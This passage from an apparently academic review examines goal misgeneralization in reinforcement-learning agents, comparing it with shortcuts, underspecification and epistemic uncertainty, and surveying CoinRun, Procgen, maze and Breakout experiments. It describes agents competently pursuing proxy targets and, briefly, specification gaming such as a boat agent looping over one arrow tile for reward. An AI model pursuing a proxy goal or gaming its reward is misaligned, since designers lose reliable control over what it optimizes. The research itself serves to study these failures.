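Alice's real weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. In the first booking, her choice scores −7 − 3 = −10, and the other flights score −12 and −13. But weights of +1, −5 and +2 also explain her choice, which then scores 7 + 2 = 9 while the others score 1 and 3. Both sets of weights also predict her second booking correctly, so her choices show that she dislikes stops but not whether she minds cost or flying at night. An assistant that happens to find the second set will book expensive night flights, the opposite of what Alice wants.

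"Go to the coin" and "go right" are a pair of solutions of the same kind. Langosco and colleagues write that their CoinRun and maze levels underspecify the mapping from state to reward, and that this makes goal misgeneralization "unavoidable" if the learning algorithm's biases don't match the intended behaviour. They concede a lot to the sceptic here, because they trace their best-known result to a cause that already had a name.

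Shah and colleagues also build on the older idea. They start from what they call the standard framework for misgeneralization, in which two settings of a network's parameters both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which setting training produces depends on the network's biases and on chance, such as its random starting values. Goal misgeneralization is a special case of this. Like underspecification, the framework shows that training could produce either the intended goal or the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it does not predict which.

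However, not every example is strictly underspecified. In one version of the maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and varied the region's size. When the region was larger than one square, going to the corner did not always reach the cheese, so the training levels contained evidence against the proxy. The agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Similarly, Shah and colleagues point out that the agent that collected useless shields was rewarded during training for apples and never for shields, so it had the information to tell the two goals apart.

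In both of these cases, the wrong goal fitted the training data less well than the right one, but well enough for the network to learn it. A sceptic can still call the result a shortcut, since networks can learn features that are not perfectly reliable. But ambiguity in the training data then does not fully explain why the network learned the wrong goal.

### Uncertainty about the environment

The ideas of shortcuts and underspecification come from work on machine learning in general, but Ghosh and colleagues wrote about reinforcement learning and tested their method on Procgen. They argue that an agent with limited training is in effect uncertain about which environment it is in, even if it can see everything relevant on the screen.

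Their illustration is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read the maps of a fixed set of training zoos perfectly, so standard training leads it to rely on maps. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would work better, even though it was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

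To make this precise, write D for the evidence the agent gets from its training contexts and P(M | D) for the probability, given that evidence, that the true environment is M. Ghosh and colleagues define an "epistemic POMDP", a problem in which each episode begins by drawing an environment from this distribution. The agent then acts in that environment without being able to observe which one it is. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process whose state the agent can only partly observe, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part is a gap in its knowledge.) They prove that if the true environment comes from the assumed prior distribution, a policy's expected return at test time is

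J(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) · J_M(π)

where J_M(π) is its return in environment M. The best policy for new levels is the one with the highest average over all the environments that the evidence leaves open.

The coin example fits this framework with one extra assumption, though Ghosh and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose the training levels leave a probability p that the coin gives the 10-point reward and 1 − p that reaching the end of the level does. In a test level, the coin is 30 steps away and off the direct route. The end is 100 steps away, or 120 with a detour to the coin. With CoinRun's discount of 0.999 per step, running straight to the end has an expected value of 9.05 × (1 − p). Fetching the coin first and then continuing, if the episode has not ended, has an expected value of 9.70 × p + 8.87 × (1 − p). The detour is better when p is above about 2%, so an agent that allowed for its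 own uncertainty would pick up the coin on the way unless it was nearly certain that the coin was worthless. On this account, the trained agent's mistake is that it does not hedge, which can be explained without reference to goals.

A further experiment suggests why an agent might persist in such a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues turned a standard image-labelling task into a game in which an agent guesses the label of one picture until it gets it right, losing a point for each wrong guess. An agent trained with the DQN algorithm either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess at every step. It had learned in training to be right the first time, so it did not need to learn how to respond to a wrong guess. Agents that switched to random guesses after a first mistake, or worked through the labels in order of confidence, performed equally well in training and better on new pictures.

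The same reasoning could explain the agent that followed its partner to the coloured spheres in the wrong order while its penalties mounted. Its training partners had always been right, so it had never needed to reconsider following them. This example probably fits the theory better than the coin does, because the penalties gave the agent evidence it could have acted on during the episode.

For the coin, the argument is weak because it depends on an assumed prior. Ghosh and colleagues mainly study new contexts drawn from the training distribution, and Kirk and colleagues note that they consider no other change of distribution. If every environment puts the coin at the end of the level, "go right" and "go to the coin" earn the same reward, and the agent has no reason to hedge between them. The calculation above works only because it assumes the coin might be somewhere else, and nothing in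 the ordinary training levels suggests that.

### Factors that always went together

Kirk and colleagues come closest to describing the moved-coin test. In their survey, a context can consist of several factors, such as friction and gravity, and a researcher can vary the factors together in training and separately in the test. In one version, which they call "combinatorial interpolation", each factor takes a value the agent has met in training, but the combination is new. A policy that performs well in this test shows what linguists and machine learning researchers call systematicity, the ability to recombine familiar parts.

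The positions of the coin and of the end of the level are two such factors. Suppose the training levels are between 60 and 100 squares long and the coin is always at the end, so its position ranges from square 60 to square 100. A 90-square test level with its coin at square 70 combines two familiar values in a new way. A coin at square 30 is harder, because no training level had a coin so close to the start.

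Kirk and colleagues do not apply their scheme to the coin, and the label it would get depends on how combinatorial interpolation is defined. They also define it geometrically, as a test inside the convex hull of the training contexts, which is the area inside a rubber band stretched around those contexts when they are plotted on a graph. But their own example, with friction and gravity both at 0.5, lies outside that area. Taken literally, the geometric definition would also exclude the moved coin. Levels in which the coin is always at the end form a straight line on the graph, so their convex hull contains only points on that line, and any gap between the coin and the end would count as extrapolation.

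The survey's analysis fits the results well. Kirk and colleagues explain that if two factors are tightly linked in training, a policy cannot learn that they vary independently, and all forms of generalization become harder. Loosening the link should help, and they write that "even a small amount of additional variety can improve performance". Agents collected the coin more often when 2% of training levels had it in a random place. Gradually enlarging the cheese region in the maze also loosened a link, and agents improved, though slowly.

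Kirk and colleagues also give a general explanation for poor transfer that would apply to the coin almost unchanged. A trained model performs worse when features it relies on change in the test environment. Their survey lists methods from 2020 that try to prevent this by learning only features that stay reliable across several training contexts.

Still, running such a test took more than describing it. CoinRun identifies its levels only by seed, so Langosco and colleagues had to alter the game to move the coin. The survey also sorts tests by how the test contexts relate to the training contexts, but it does not sort failures by what the agent does.

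### Who cited whom

If safety researchers had renamed an old idea without reading the literature on it, that literature should be missing from their reference lists. The table lists the citations among the works discussed here.

| Work cited | By Langosco and colleagues (2022) | By Shah and colleagues (2022) | By Kirk and colleagues (journal version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and co-authors, on shortcuts | Yes | No | No |
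| D'Amour and co-authors, on underspecification | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Procgen paper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| The survey by Kirk and colleagues | Yes | No | – |
| Langosco and colleagues | – | Yes | No |
| Shah and colleagues | Yes, as forthcoming | – | No |

The charge does not hold against Langosco and colleagues. In their 2022 paper, they place goal misgeneralization within out-of-distribution generalization and say that reinforcement learning researchers are working on such problems. They cite work on transferring robot policies from simulation and on policies that withstand disturbances, and they thank Robert Kirk, the survey's lead author, for feedback on drafts. Their main omission is a paper by Ghosh and colleagues, which was a year old by then and used the same games.

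Shah et al. are more vulnerable to the charge, because they cite CoinRun, Procgen and D'Amour et al. but not the survey, shortcut learning or Ghosh et al. However, they state plainly that goal misgeneralization is a subproblem of robustness, "whether described as" distributional shift, underspecification or spurious correlation.

The journal version of the survey, in turn, cites neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues. Kirk had commented on a draft of the Langosco paper, so he knew of that work. He and his co-authors may have seen no need for a separate category, or may have thought it outside the scope of a survey of benchmarks and methods.

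The survey also cites neither Geirhos and co-authors nor D'Amour and co-authors, which weakens the case for prior art. If reinforcement learning researchers had routinely explained their agents' failures as shortcuts or underspecification, a long survey of the field would probably have cited the main papers on both. Of these three works, only the safety papers applied those concepts to what agents pursue.

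### What a general concept leaves out

The main reply to the sceptic is that all four ideas are too broad. When Shah and colleagues turned their agent's view upside down, it got stuck among the coloured spheres, but when they gave it a misleading partner, it navigated skilfully and visited the spheres in the wrong order. Underspecification explains both results, because many policies fit the training episodes but behave differently in unfamiliar ones. The agent may also have relied on a shortcut in both tests, and both were outside the training distribution. Someone who knew only these concepts could predict that the agent might fail, but not whether it would get stuck or navigate skilfully in the wrong order.

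The zookeeper example shows how easily the difference goes unnoticed. A robot that misreads its map and walks into the wrong enclosure looks competent as it fails, while one that gets stuck at the gate does not. Ghosh and colleagues measure success by expected return, which is the same for both if neither reaches the otters. The distinction can also be hard to apply. The robot in the wrong enclosure may still be trying to reach the otters, but an observer who sees it walk confidently to the wrong place could mistake its map-reading error for a wrong goal.

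A sceptic could answer that older terms can express the division as well. If capability roughly means understanding the environment's dynamics and the goal roughly means understanding its rewards, goal misgeneralization is underspecification of the reward when the dynamics are well specified. By 2016, researchers had a precise account of the reward half from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Langosco and colleagues credit Amin and Singh with distinguishing two reasons why this can fail. The first is that some changes to a reward function, such as doubling every reward, don't affect which policies are best, so no behaviour could reveal them. The second, which Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, is that the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would require different behaviour in some situation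 the observer has not seen.

The second case closely matches the coin example, and Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can arise from it. But in inverse reinforcement learning the observer isn't told the reward, whereas in CoinRun the designers wrote a correct reward function and the agent received rewards from it throughout training. The earlier result did not obviously imply that the same ambiguity could remain when the rewards were correct, though it may seem to in hindsight.

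Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralization is a natural category because it has distinct causes and poses distinct problems. The claim about causes is hard to defend, because they trace their own main examples to underspecification, which causes many other failures. It is more plausible that the problems are distinct, since a confused agent and one that competently heads for the wrong place affect the world differently, even if the same gap in the training data produced both.

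### A known failure with a new division

A position between the two sides fits these papers best. Researchers already knew that a learned proxy can break when conditions change, and they had several names for this. But they did not usually classify the resulting failures by whether the agent remained competent. Langosco and colleagues take a similar position in their own account of earlier work.

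Even the division was not new in 2021, since Hubinger and colleagues and Mikulik had drawn it in 2019. Langosco and colleagues also mention the term "reward-result gap", which Leike and co-authors used in 2018 for the difference between what designers trained a model to optimize and what it appears to be optimizing. Informal discussions of related worries go back at least to 2016. But all of this earlier discussion came from people concerned with AI safety, and none of it reported a trained agent that showed the failure. On the middle view, the contribution of the work in 2021 and 2022 was to produce the failure deliberately in reinforcement learning agents, count it separately and define it.

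Recent papers' use of the term is consistent with this. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Kirk and colleagues and Langosco and colleagues together in its opening sentence, for the general point that agents may behave very differently in unseen environments. It then presents goal misgeneralization as a particular instance of coherent behaviour in such environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) treats acting capably in new situations and using that capability for the designer's goal as separate requirements for safe generalization. The doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a short section on goal misgeneralization in a chapter on agents that plan towards impossible targets.

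These three works suggest that some reinforcement learning researchers now find the division useful and use it alongside the older vocabulary, but three works are too few to establish what the field as a whole thinks.

The middle view would be wrong if reinforcement learning researchers had already described trained agents that skilfully pursued the wrong target, and had distinguished them from agents that stopped acting competently. A recorded example would be stronger evidence of this than a general concept that could have covered the case.

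## What CoinRun and Procgen could and could not detect

Generalization benchmarks are the obvious place to look for any earlier record of reinforcement learning agents competently pursuing a wrong target. CoinRun is the most promising, because Koch and colleagues only had to move its coin to produce their best-known example. Each score in the original CoinRun study averages 10,000 episodes, so its agents had many chances to fail in unusual ways. Yet neither that study nor the Procgen paper reports an agent that ran past the coin, because of how their designers chose the test levels.

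### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe and colleagues wanted to know how many levels an agent must train on before it plays new levels as well as the ones it trained on. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets. They also compared a simple three-layer convolutional network familiar from Atari research with a deeper one called IMPALA. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image.

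The table gives the percentage of levels that the agents solved.

| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
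| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks' success rates were about 33 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring this gap below 2 points, and the simple network still had a 12-point gap with that many. Earlier work on transfer had used far smaller training sets. Closing the gap took even more levels in RandomMazes, a game where the agent sees only the squares around it. The gap there was 24 points with 1,000 training mazes and fell below 1 point only at 64,000.

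Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues had found the same pattern in simpler mazes, where the highest possible score was 2.1. Their convolutional agents reached that score on every training set, but on new mazes they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. Agents without convolutional layers did as well in training but worse on new mazes, scoring only 1.6 after training on 1,000.

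The researchers' explanation for this difference comes close to addressing what an agent pursues. A convolutional network tends to treat an object the same way wherever it appears, which suits a game where an object's reward does not depend on its location. The CoinRun agents that ran past the moved coin also had convolutional networks, so this tendency was not enough to make them pursue the coin rather than its usual location when the coin had never moved in training.

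*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* extended the experiment to 16 games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, training scores also rose as the set grew past a certain size, whereas in supervised learning they usually fall with more data. The researchers suggest that a large set of levels acts as a curriculum, since skills learned on easier levels help with harder ones.

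They also imitated the older Atari setup by giving agents a fixed sequence of levels. An agent reached the second level only by completing the first, and any failure sent it back to the start. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels, which looked like progress. But when the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

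### What regularization did

Regularization is the general name for methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. Cobbe and colleagues tested several on agents with 500 training levels:

- L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights in the network, noticeably reduced the gap.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also reduced it, but by less.
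- Data augmentation, here covering random rectangles of the image with random colours, raised scores on new levels.
- Batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside the network on a similar scale, raised them significantly.
- Randomness in the agent's actions helped more than any of the others.

Combining L2 regularization, augmentation and batch normalization worked only slightly better than the best of them alone. The researchers took this as a sign that the methods addressed similar causes.

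Randomness can reduce memorization without eliminating it, so the result for random actions is compatible with Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues' finding that added randomness did not prevent overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues tested whether randomness raised scores on new levels, and found that it did. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested whether agents could still memorize mazes with arbitrary rewards, and found that they could, even though random starting positions improved test scores a little.

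The Procgen paper varied the size of the network instead of the regularization. Larger networks learned faster and generalized better, while the simple Atari network learned almost nothing.

All of these methods make an agent less dependent on the details of particular training levels. "Run right" does not depend on such details, so there is no reason to expect the methods to discourage it. For example, covering random parts of the image will sometimes hide the coin, but that does not hurt the performance of an agent that is just running right.

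### Why the benchmark could not separate the coin from the end

Cobbe and colleagues drew the training and test levels from the same distribution so that the gap between training and test scores would measure overfitting. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues likewise recommended training and test sets that are "statistically tied". This is good practice for detecting memorization, because if the test levels differed in some other way, a low score might be due to that difference instead.

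But it leaves a blind spot. Let C be any set of levels from the ordinary CoinRun generator. The coin is at the far right in all of them, so apart from small differences in route,

R("run right", C) = R("get the coin", C)

The equation holds for both training and test levels, so the two policies have the same test score and the same generalization gap, however many levels are added. The agent with the deeper network, trained on unlimited levels, solved 98.3% of new ones with no gap, but that result is equally consistent with both policies.

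A same-distribution test can still expose some wrong targets that earn reward in the training levels but not across the whole distribution. In Procgen's ordinary maze game, the cheese can be anywhere, so an agent that headed for the top right corner would do badly on new mazes, and the standard test would show it. Langosco and colleagues had to alter the training mazes to produce that failure, but they could leave CoinRun's training levels alone because the generator already always put the coin at the end of the level. Whether the benchmark can detect a wrong target therefore depends on what each game's generator varies.

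Procgen's generators vary the layout of a level, the choice of images, and where and when objects appear. The Procgen paper states that to master a game an agent must learn a policy "robust across all axes of variation". That is true of the axes the generators vary, but they do not vary the distance between the coin and the end of the level.

Training on more levels also makes it easier to distinguish competent failure from poor skill. An agent trained on 100 levels fails a third of new ones even with the coin in its usual place, so if it missed a moved coin, poor skill could explain the failure. An agent that solves 98% of new levels can clearly run and jump well enough, so if it failed to take a coin within reach, there would have to be another explanation. By closing the generalization gap, benchmark researchers were producing agents in which competent failure would have been easy to recognize,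 but they had no levels that would trigger it.

The original CoinRun paper also introduced CoinRun-Platforms, a game in which running right would be a poor strategy. Several coins lie scattered across platforms, and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns 9 more. The researchers trained new agents for this game but did not test the CoinRun agents on it. Such a test would have been hard to interpret, because the levels are larger and more difficult, and finding every coin takes memory, which the standard CoinRun agent lacked.

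### Two agents with the same score

Moving the coin would not have been enough if researchers had recorded only the return. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

Two agents each collect the coin in 98% of their training levels, for an average return of 9.8. A researcher then tests the first agent, the runner, on 1,000 levels where the coin has moved, and the second, the freezer, on 1,000 levels where the coin is in its usual place but the colours are different. The freezer stands still in most of its test levels because it no longer recognizes what is on the screen.

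| Invented results | Runner, coin moved | Freezer, colours changed |
|---|---|---|
| Took the coin | 400 | 400 |
| Reached the end without the coin | 570 | 0 |
| Died | 30 | 50 |
| Ran out of time | 0 | 550 |
| Average return | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Generalization gap | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Average progress through failed levels | 97% | 12% |

The two agents have the same return and the same gap, although one has kept its skills and the other has lost them. Recording how each episode ended distinguishes them. Of the runner's 600 failures, 570 (95%) ended with the agent safely at the far end.

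The count of runs that reach the end without the coin needs careful interpretation. The agent that froze was tested on levels where the coin was still at the end, so it could not have reached the end without getting the coin. Average progress through the level is a fairer comparison because it means the same thing in both tests. It is also easy to record, since the simulator already tracks the agent's position.

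The runner's progress shows that it is competent, but not that it ignores the coin. To test that, the researcher needs to know how often an agent would hit the coin by accident. Suppose a policy that cannot see the coin gets it in 390 of the same 1,000 levels. The runner's 400 is then barely better than chance. If that policy gets it in only 200, the coin must be attracting the runner to some extent, even though the runner usually misses it. Langosco and colleagues included a baseline of this kind and counted the two failures separately.

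To detect that an agent has learned the wrong target, researchers therefore need to change the levels and record what the agent does. Recording its behavior on ordinary levels alone would not help, because an agent that reaches the end of those levels also reaches the coin.

### What a seed hides

In a 2021 survey, Kirk and colleagues criticized benchmarks like Procgen because a seed fixes the whole level. Researchers can choose how many seeds to use for training, but they cannot change one feature while holding everything else constant. The survey concludes that such benchmarks test a "general" form of generalization and make it hard to work on any specific kind.

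This design was common. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 21 generate levels from seeds, though some of those also let researchers control particular features. Only 20 vary the reward function, and all of those also vary something else.

According to Kirk and colleagues, measuring generalization along one feature in a seed-based game requires either labelling the generated levels or taking the generator apart. Labelling would be enough for some features, such as platform height. A researcher could generate many CoinRun levels, pick out those with unusually high platforms, and test agents on them. Labelling would not work for the coin's position, because every seed puts the coin at the end of the level.

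The survey recommends environments that generate most of a level at random but let researchers control important features. In MiniHack, one of its examples, researchers can describe a level in detail and have the program fill in the rest. Another example is Obstacle Tower, a 3D game with random layouts and adjustable visual features.

Kirk and colleagues also object to reporting generalization as a single number. They want researchers to test agents on several sets of levels, each for a different type of generalization, and to show the results side by side. The two invented agents might have the following average returns on such sets.

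| Invented returns | Ordinary new levels | Coin moved | Colours changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 9.8 | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| Freezer | 9.8 | 9.6 | 4.0 |

These scores distinguish the agents and show which change each one handles badly. From the runner's row, a researcher would have good reason to suspect that the runner had learned something about the coin's position. A test that produced these scores would have been an improvement on the standard one.

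The survey's proposal still can't identify goal misgeneralization. A third agent might become confused and stop moving whenever a coin appears in an unfamiliar place, and it would have the same three scores as the runner. The proposal adds test sets, but each still yields an average return, so someone would have to look at what the agents did to tell them apart.

### Inside a CoinRun agent

Before anyone moved the coin, *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, closely examined the network of a CoinRun agent that failed only about one level in 200. Jacob Hilton, who led the work, was also one of the Procgen paper's four authors, so the team knew the benchmark well.

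They focused on the critic. Because the coin is the only reward, the critic's estimate of future reward amounts to the probability that the agent will complete the level, with a discount for delay. The researchers used a method called integrated gradients to divide each estimate among the signals in one layer of the network. It raises all the signals together from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one changes the estimate along the way. The contributions then sum to the total change:

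Sum of contributions = estimate for the image − estimate with all signals at zero

A second technique grouped the signals into a few features, which the researchers labelled by looking at the images that activated them most strongly. One feature detected coins, and others detected buzzsaws, enemies and platform edges. Coins usually raised the estimate and enemies usually lowered it, as expected of an agent that pursued coins and avoided danger.

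A mistake by the network seemed to confirm this. The critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. The shape happened to be next to a wall, where real coins are found.

The study does not report that the agent was indifferent to the coin, and it did not test for this by moving the coin. But in discussing why some contributions had an unexpected sign, it points out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, which made such indifference possible. Suppose the network's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. On ordinary levels, the result is much the same.

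This is the ambiguity between "get the coin" and "run right", found in the critic instead of the agent's behaviour. Hilton and colleagues treated it as a reason to interpret the contributions cautiously, but did not ask what the agent would do if the coin and the wall were apart.

They also had a method that could have tested the agent's dependence on the coin without any new levels. They edited the network's weights to make the agent partly blind to a chosen feature, then counted what killed it over 10,000 levels. Blindness to buzzsaws raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%. Blindness to enemies moving left raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. The agent's other abilities stayed about the same in both cases.

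The researchers blinded the agent only to hazards. If they had blinded it to coins and it had still completed its levels, that would have suggested that it was not using coins to navigate. The result would not have been conclusive, because the edits blinded the agent only partially. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, far more than the edited agent did with visible ones. The network evidently had other ways to detect buzzsaws, and it may have had other ways to detect coins.

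This was the published agent that also ran to the end when Koch and colleagues moved the coin. An agent can therefore have a feature that detects coins and raises the critic's estimate, and still mostly ignore coins when it acts. One reason may be that the critic does not choose the actions. Another may be that the coin feature helped only because coins had always signalled the end of the level.

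Langosco and colleagues found less evidence that their own agent's critic responded to the coin. They compared its average value estimate for images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The two studies used separately trained agents and slightly different versions of the game, so both results could be correct. Langosco and colleagues also varied the coin and the stage of the level independently, whereas Hilton and colleagues analysed levels in which the two always went together.

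Hilton and colleagues came closest to the problem in their list of open questions. They noted that discussing generalization assumes some distribution of levels, and asked how researchers should choose it. Their own tests used all the levels the CoinRun generator could produce, but they said that describing CoinRun's lack of variety in its images and rules would require levels from a wider class of games. The same reasoning applies to the coin's position.

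### How researchers have used the benchmarks since

The organizers of a 2020 Procgen competition considered the same-distribution test a strength. In *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), they wrote that a Minecraft contest focused on whether algorithms could withstand a shift in domain, while theirs tested "true generalization across a task distribution". Moving the coin is the kind of shift their contest did not test.

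Procgen recommends two protocols, and the one that needs less compute became the usual choice. It trains agents on 200 levels of the easy version of each game for 25 million time steps and tests them on the full distribution of levels. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls training on the first 200 levels "common practice" and reports average training and test performance over 100 evaluation runs. On CoinRun, an agent that runs right and one that seeks the coin still get the same score under this protocol.

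*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) tested CoinRun agents outside the training distribution. The agents learned from 500 levels and then faced more difficult ones. The paper examined how well each agent's internal model of the game captured newly appearing enemies, which is a finer measurement than return. But it kept the original game's other settings, so the coin presumably stayed at the end. Like an ordinary test, an out-of-distribution test can fail to show which goal an agent has learned if the change does not separate the intended target from the proxy.

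Some 2026 work outside the standard Procgen protocol measures more than this. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* uses more than one test set, much as Kirk and colleagues recommended. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to the measurement the early benchmarks lacked, because it examines which features of a target its agents follow.

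## Wrong targets reported under other names

If a benchmark keeps the coin at the end of every level, researchers cannot tell which target an agent has learned. But between 2017 and 2021, several groups altered games and mazes to test how trained agents would perform. Any of them could have found goal misgeneralization before Koch and colleagues did.

A case counts as an earlier demonstration of goal misgeneralization only if the agent stayed competent after the change and its behaviour pointed to one identifiable wrong target. The researchers' own term for the failure shows whether they saw it as a separate kind of failure.

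### Agents that stopped coping

In Amidar, an Atari game that resembles Pac-Man, the player earns reward for crossing each line segment of a grid for the first time, while five enemies patrol the grid. For *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues built a copy of the game whose state they could edit. They trained agents from the usual starting position with an improved version of DQN, then tested them from states that no agent could have reached in training. For instance, they marked a few segments as already crossed, moved the player's starting position or shifted an enemy along its path.

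In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it left the agent closer to finishing the level. The altered games were still playable. Agents trained on them from the start earned 77% of the ordinary reward with segments filled in and 90% with a new starting position. They earned only 14% with some enemies removed, so poor scores after that change are harder to interpret.

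Witty and colleagues also observed that the agent mostly stood still after the two changes that hurt performance most, the filled segments and the new starting position. Episodes often ended before the agent crossed any segment. The network still overestimated future reward in the altered states. The researchers called the policy "exceptionally brittle" and described the problem as poor generalization. This was a capability failure, and nothing suggested that the agent was pursuing a wrong target.

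In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike and other AI safety researchers built a set of small test environments. In their distributional shift task, an agent has to cross a bridge over a lava lake to reach a goal square, and in the test the bridge is one square higher or lower than in training. They trained two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each, and the average test returns were −72.5 and −78.5. The researchers wrote that the agents behaved erratically, for example by running straight at the lava or bumping into the same wall for the whole episode.

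An agent that runs straight at the lava may be heading for where the bridge used to be. Even then, the fault would be a memorized path rather than a wrong target, because its old route led to the right goal, which had not moved.

Leike and co-authors' classification of their tasks is more informative about novelty than the lava result. In their "specification" problems, the reward function differs from what the designer wants, and agents skilfully exploit the difference. In one boat race, they go back and forth over a single arrow tile instead of completing laps. In their "robustness" problems, the reward function is correct and something else makes reward harder to get. An agent that runs past the coin has a correct reward function, but it behaves like the agents in the specification problems.

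Leike and co-authors also suggested that specification problems deserve higher priority in safety research than robustness problems. They reasoned that an agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because a more robust agent would probably gather more reward. That argument does not apply to the coin example, where running right already earns full reward in training. So in 2017, even AI safety researchers had no separate category for this failure.

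### Breakout with the pieces moved

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) used altered versions of the game to test a program that learns rules about how objects affect one another and uses those rules to plan. For comparison, they trained two versions of A3C, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. One received only the image, and the other also received data about the objects in it. The table gives average scores on the altered game without further training on it.

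| Altered game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object data | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls to juggle and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |
| Rewarding bricks on one side, penalized bricks on the other | −3.80 | 1.55 | 5.77 |

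A3C's scores varied widely between episodes, but overall it lost competence. Kansky and colleagues wrote that raising the paddle was enough to "confuse" A3C, which had not learned how its actions moved the paddle or how the paddle moved the ball.

The test with two kinds of brick comes closer to measuring what goal the agent had learned. Kansky and colleagues trained new agents on a version where bricks of six colours gave a point and bricks of two colours took one away. Penalized bricks appeared in random positions 33% of the time. In the test, all the rewarding bricks were on one side, so an agent that had learned what earns reward should have aimed there. A3C showed no preference for either side.

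This result could mean that the agent had learned a wrong target, "hit any brick", which would have earned points in training because most bricks were good. It could equally mean that the agent preferred the good bricks but could not aim. Kansky and colleagues did not try to distinguish between these explanations, since they were testing whether the programs had learned the causes of reward. They described the failure in terms of generalization and causal understanding.

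### Mazes where the goal could have moved

*A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) came very close to the right experiment. The researchers tested whether an agent remembered the way to a goal in a 3D maze, which it saw from its own point of view. Each time the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points and reappeared in the same maze to look for the goal again, until 1,200 steps had passed.

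To measure this, they divided the time the agent took to find the goal the first time by the average time it took to find it again. For example, if the agent reaches the goal at steps 300, 400, 500 and 600, it took 300 steps the first time and an average of 100 after that, so the ratio is 3. A ratio near 1 means that the first visit did not help the agent find the goal faster later.

They trained agents on up to 1,000 mazes and tested them on 100 new ones, where the ratio was close to 1. They also tested the agents on two very simple mazes, each with a short and a long way to the goal. The agent took the short way 50.4% of the time in one and 42.6% in the other, and neither rate was distinguishable from chance. In the simpler of the two, it set off in whichever direction it was facing.

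The agent kept some skill, since it still found goals in new mazes and did so better when trained on 100 mazes instead of 10. But it was looking for the right thing, and its failure was one of ability. Dhiman and colleagues concluded that it could not "exploit map-information" in unfamiliar mazes.

In other experiments, the researchers kept both the maze and the goal fixed throughout training. Those agents learned nearly the shortest route, even from random starting points. If the researchers had moved the goal after training, the agents might well have gone to its old location, but they tested these agents with the goal still in place and trained separate ones for random goals. Later work on goal misgeneralization did move the goal after training. It also used many training mazes, so memorized routes could not explain the result.

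### Observational overfitting

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "observational overfitting" for cases where an agent learns to depend on something irrelevant on the screen. Its first example was an agent that played *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The agent was rewarded for moving right through 47 training levels, then tested on 11 others.

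Saliency maps show which parts of an image most affect a network's output. Here they highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen and the clouds and textures in the background. Both correlate with progress through a level. The game responds to the same moves in the same way each time, so the timer can indicate where the character is and when to jump. The background moves backwards as the character runs forwards.

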